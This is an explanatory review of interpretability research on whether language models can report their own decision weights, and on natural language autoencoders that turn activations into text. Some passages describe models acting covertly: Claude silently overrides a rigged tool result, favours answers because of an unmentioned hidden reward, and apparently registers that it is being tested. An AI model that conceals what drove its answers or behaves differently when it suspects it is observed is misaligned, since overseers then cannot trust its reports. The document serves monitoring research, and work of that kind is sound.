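To train the models to report their weights, Plunkett and colleagues showed each model the correct weights for half the characters and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. After training, GPT-4o's reports accounted for 55% of the variation in its weights, up from 29%. The researchers note that the best correlation found for people is about 0.80.

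A doctor may correctly state how much weight she gives each factor just by reciting her training, but a model can't infer from common sense that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings. The original models, which had only general information about what people usually want, did about as badly as one would expect. Their role was the same as that of the strangers in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment, but unlike those strangers, they failed.

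This advantage disappears with the new characters, for whom the models relied on their existing assumptions, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would like. If those assumptions were ordinary, common sense would also have produced accurate reports. Some of the improvement may also come from learning to use the scale. A model might at first report a weight of +80 for noise because noise matters a lot, when the correct weight is −80 because the character wants less of it. Practice with other characters would correct this mistake without teaching the model anything about how it chooses. Comparing a model's reports with another model's guesses about the same choices would help separate these explanations.

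Setting the weights also doesn't determine how the model chooses. The formula defines which choices count as correct, but a model may reach them without adding anything up. As Hoffman warned about doctors, an equation that predicts every choice need not describe the steps that produced it. A model that states its weights perfectly has correctly reported how strongly each attribute affects its choices, but not the steps it took to make them.

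### Choosing first, reporting later

Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the models had consulted their own decision-making. Training on choices might also have taught a model to state matching weights without inspecting how it chooses.

Atkinson, Plunkett and colleagues repeated the experiment on the open-weight Qwen3 models. They trained adapters, small sets of added numbers that change how a model's layers behave while its original numbers stay fixed. In an early version of the 32-billion-parameter model, saved at checkpoint 1,000, the weights implied by the model's choices correlated 0.82 with the target weights, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with the implied weights. By checkpoint 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model on reports.

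A model can learn to choose by a set of weights without learning to state them. The smaller Qwen3 models also learned to choose well, but their reports of the new weights never became accurate. Reports from the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended up negatively correlated with their choices, which Atkinson and colleagues can't explain.

The researchers removed the adapter from successive layers to find out what had changed between the two checkpoints. The later checkpoint depended on layers five or six places closer to the input than the earlier one did. They suggest that the model already had some means of putting stored information into words, and that preferences stored in too late a layer couldn't reach it.

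They tested this idea on the 14-billion-parameter model, which has 40 layers. Its reports were poor when training could change every layer, but markedly more accurate when training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20. Ericsson and Simon thought that people can report information only if it is held in the right kind of memory. Similarly, whether these models can report information seems to depend partly on where in the model it is held.

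### Testing for a shared cause

Atkinson and colleagues then asked whether they could identify a model that reports accurately without reading its reports. They held the early and late versions fixed and trained a small adapter on each for the same new character, using the same data. They kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the one built on the late version reported accurately.

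For each model, they estimated how much every part of the adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting, which gave two lists of scores. They compared the lists by cosine similarity:

similarity = (sum of products of matching scores) ÷ (length of list 1 × length of list 2)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared scores. Suppose an adapter has two parts. The parts' scores are 3 and 4 for choosing, and 4 and 3 for reporting, so the similarity is (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. If only the first part mattered for choosing and only the second for reporting, the similarity would be 0.

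The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. Because the scores estimate what an intervention would do, the researchers also intervened directly. They switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Accurate reporters needed one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts as the others to recover the same share of the effect.

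These results support a shared cause for the choices and the accurate reports. But the evidence is narrower than the number of pairs suggests, because all 32 accurate reporters start from one version of the model and all 32 inaccurate ones from another. Any other difference between those two versions could recur in every pair. The two groups' scores also overlap, and the method can't reliably classify a single model. Atkinson and colleagues point out that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but come from an unrelated mechanism.

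A model's choice and its report can share a cause without the model consulting its decision process. Training may have left it with a stored description of a character, such as "Gregor Samsa hates noisy washing machines", which it uses both to choose and to answer questions. The report is then grounded in the preference, because changing the stored description would change both the choice and the report. But if something else made the model disregard noise on one occasion, it might still say that noise had mattered. A researcher could test this by blocking the preference's effect on a single choice, without changing the preference, and asking the model about that choice.

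### When the behaviour changes

If a model has only learned which explanations to give, they should become inaccurate when its behaviour changes. Guo and colleagues tested this by training models to describe how an answer would change without a certain cue.

Suppose Qwen3-8B answers A to a question with a hint and B without it. The correct explanation is that removing the hint would change the answer to B. But training the model on such explanations also changes its other behaviour, and afterwards it may answer B with or without the hint. A model that had memorised the explanation would still produce it, although it would now be wrong.

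The researchers trained on explanations of the original model's behaviour, but added a penalty for behaving differently from that model:

training loss = explanation error + λ × change in behaviour

With λ set to 1, the model's behaviour still changed somewhat, and its explanations tended to change with it. The table covers the cases where the original and current behaviour required different explanations.

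| Task | Cue | Disagreements settled in favour of current behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | a suggested answer | 79% |
| Judging people's conduct in personal stories | whether the story is told in the first or third person | 82% |
| Refusing or granting requests | the user's stated role | 63% |

Without the penalty (λ = 0), the result reversed, and the explanations matched the original model's behaviour better than the current model's. The objection that a model may merely learn to repeat the explanations it was trained on therefore applies to training without the penalty but is mostly wrong about training with it, even though both used the same explanations.

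Guo and colleagues replaced Qwen's training explanations with explanations of a Llama model's behaviour. The two models behaved the same way in only 53% of cases. The trained Qwen still explained its own behaviour better than Llama's, although its accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

They also mixed in training that changed the model's behaviour without explaining the change. In one case, they taught it answers to nonsense questions, which it couldn't have known beforehand. For 90.5% of those answers, it then correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint, while a model without the nonsense training performed at chance. The model's explanations also reflected changes produced by training on more realistic material, such as ordinary conversations and examples of direct refusals. All this training took place alongside the training on explanations, so the experiments don't show whether the explanations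 would reflect changes made months later.

Guo and colleagues also copied activations from one question to another at many layers and positions. Where copying changed the answer, it tended to change the explanation too. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.527 for the model trained without the penalty.

That is good evidence of grounding, but the model may be using the shortcut that Singh and colleagues described for self-prediction, by silently working out what it would answer without the hint. Its report would then show that the hint affected the answer, but not how.

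### Turning activations into text and back

Training on reports works only if someone can supply the right answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this requirement. (An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it.) Their method, developed at Anthropic, has four steps:

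1. Record an activation h at one layer of the model under study.
2. Feed it to the "verbalizer", a copy of the model, which writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give only the description to the "reconstructor", another copy that ends at the same layer, which produces a rebuilt activation ĥ.
4. Adjust both copies to reduce the rebuilding error, ‖h − ĥ‖², which is the squared distance between the two activations.

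They measure success as the share of the variation in activations that survives the round trip:

variance explained = 1 − (average error ÷ average squared distance of activations from their mean)

If the average distance is 0.5 and the average error is 0.15, the result is 0.7. The networks for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can give a low rebuilding error without being true, or even in English. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the rebuilding improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had told to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point in a text. This means the descriptions began as one model's guesses about another's processing. The researchers also penalised the verbalizer for drifting from its initial style. Paraphrasing the descriptions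 or translating them into French hardly affected the rebuilding, so there is little sign that they contain a private code.

The verbalizer is a separately trained copy of the model it describes, and it receives one activation and no transcript. Its text is closer to a translation of that activation than to a model's report on itself, and it can mention things that the model leaves out of its reply.

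In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 solved a sum using a software tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and gone back to it. An attribution graph supported this, because features for a number ending in 91 were already active while the model read the question.

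Descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model was reading. One description of a passage about Korean records named a historical source that did not appear in the passage. General themes were more reliable than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using the descriptions to suggest hypotheses, then checking those by other means.

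### Identifying a state without explaining it

Anthropic's announcement for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the rebuilding error can't justify that claim, because a description can contain enough information to identify a state while being wrong about what the state does.

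They imagine a description with two claims. The first is that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough to rebuild the activation, deleting the second would not raise the error. The error also doesn't depend on whether the stated purpose is the real one, so replacing the second claim with "the model is estimating the reader's social class" would change the error only as far as the new words moved the rebuilt activation.

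Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that the truth of a description's claims affects the reconstruction error. Deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones. But all of those claims were about the text, not about what the model was doing with it. False claims on a related subject also lowered the error more than false claims on an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that closeness of topic lowers the error, and that true claims do better because they are usually closer.

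Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a publicly released verbalizer and reconstructor in a similar way. He treated the verbalizer's own description of an activation as the true one and used the reconstructor to see which of two descriptions fitted better:

| Rival description | How often the true description fitted better |
|---|---|
| One written for a different conversation | 320 of 320 comparisons |
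| The same description with one claim made false | 60.2%, with a standard error of 6.7 points |

The second result comes from only 35 cases and is about 1.5 standard errors above the 50% expected by chance. It also covers only claims that anyone could check against the conversation. Claims about the model's own processing could be easier or harder to tell apart, but nothing in the training specifically rewards getting them right. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) makes the same criticism of the rebuilding test and proposes training the model under study to make its activations easier to read.

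### What the interventions add

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did more than measure rebuilding. They also edited descriptions, converted the original and edited versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's state:

new activation = old activation + strength × (activation rebuilt from edited text − activation rebuilt from original text)

In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme about someone grabbing a carrot. The description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit, and the model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and replaced related words, such as "carrots" with "cheese". With a strong enough intervention, the model stopped using "rabbit", and about half of its attempts ended in "mouse" or "house". Since "mouse" was in the edited description, the intervention may simply have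 made that word more likely.

A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited its descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, the resulting intervention produced more odd numbers than a random change did.

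Šekrst and Geld accept that this state affects the choice, but deny that the experiment shows it is a "belief" about reward. The model might respond as it would to a new instruction that even numbers lose points. The distinction may not matter much to someone who wants to know what drove the answer, since information about the reward influenced the number in either case.

A more serious problem is that the intervention adds information. If a colleague tells a doctor that a patient's test for shingles was negative, she may change her diagnosis, but that doesn't show she had relied on the test before. In the same way, adding "penalty" can change the model's answer without showing that "reward" produced the original one. The best evidence that it did is a simpler comparison, in which the model always gave an odd number when its instructions didn't include the formula. But this result varied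 with small changes to the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on the version of the model that Anthropic offers to the public.

Šekrst and Geld are right that a low rebuilding error doesn't prove that an explanation is correct. The interventions do test some explanations, because the verbalizer wasn't trained on the model's later behaviour, but each success supports only the specific claim tested. Researchers could make the test stricter by writing two rival accounts of what a state does that predict different changes in behaviour, then intervening to see which prediction holds. Šekrst and Geld recommend testing a sample of such claims and reporting the rest separately, as hypotheses.

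Researchers worry most about cases with no independent check, such as a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned testing more often in real tests than in ordinary use, and less often when the tests were made more realistic. This suggests that some internal state differs between the two situations. But that state might be a response to artificial wording or a familiar exam format, and the experiments can't show that "I am being tested" is the right description of it.

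### Whether better rebuilding brings better explanations

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether a verbalizer could reveal why Qwen3-8B had made a mistake. They gave the model 30 exam questions with the correct options marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. When it answered wrongly, they removed the mark from the wrong option and asked again to find out whether the mark had caused the error. Another language model tried to judge whether it had, using the verbalizer's description of the activation at the final mark.

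Its success improved during the first 100 rounds of the verbalizer's training but not during the next 400. Giving the verbalizer activations from more layers and earlier positions didn't help either. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several methods of reading activations, including this one, predicted the effects of changing a prompt no better than a method that used only the transcript.

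They also had Qwen solve mathematics problems without writing any working, and checked whether the descriptions mentioned a suitable technique. The descriptions did so more often early in training than later, even though the rebuilding kept improving. This is what one would expect from Šekrst and Geld's argument, because training rewards details that help to rebuild an activation, whether or not they help to explain an answer. But the grader could judge only whether a technique was plausible for the problem, so it might have approved one that Qwen hadn't used.

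The descriptions were more useful for finding out what information the model had encoded. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen predicted the native language of an essay's writer more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself. Its activations evidently held information that it couldn't use well when asked directly.

Bazzani and Mossing also reduced the number of false statements by adding a short final stage of training, in which a language model acting as a judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. The judge could score only claims it could check against the text. It could penalise a verbalizer for inventing a symptom, but not for misstating how a symptom in the text had affected a diagnosis.
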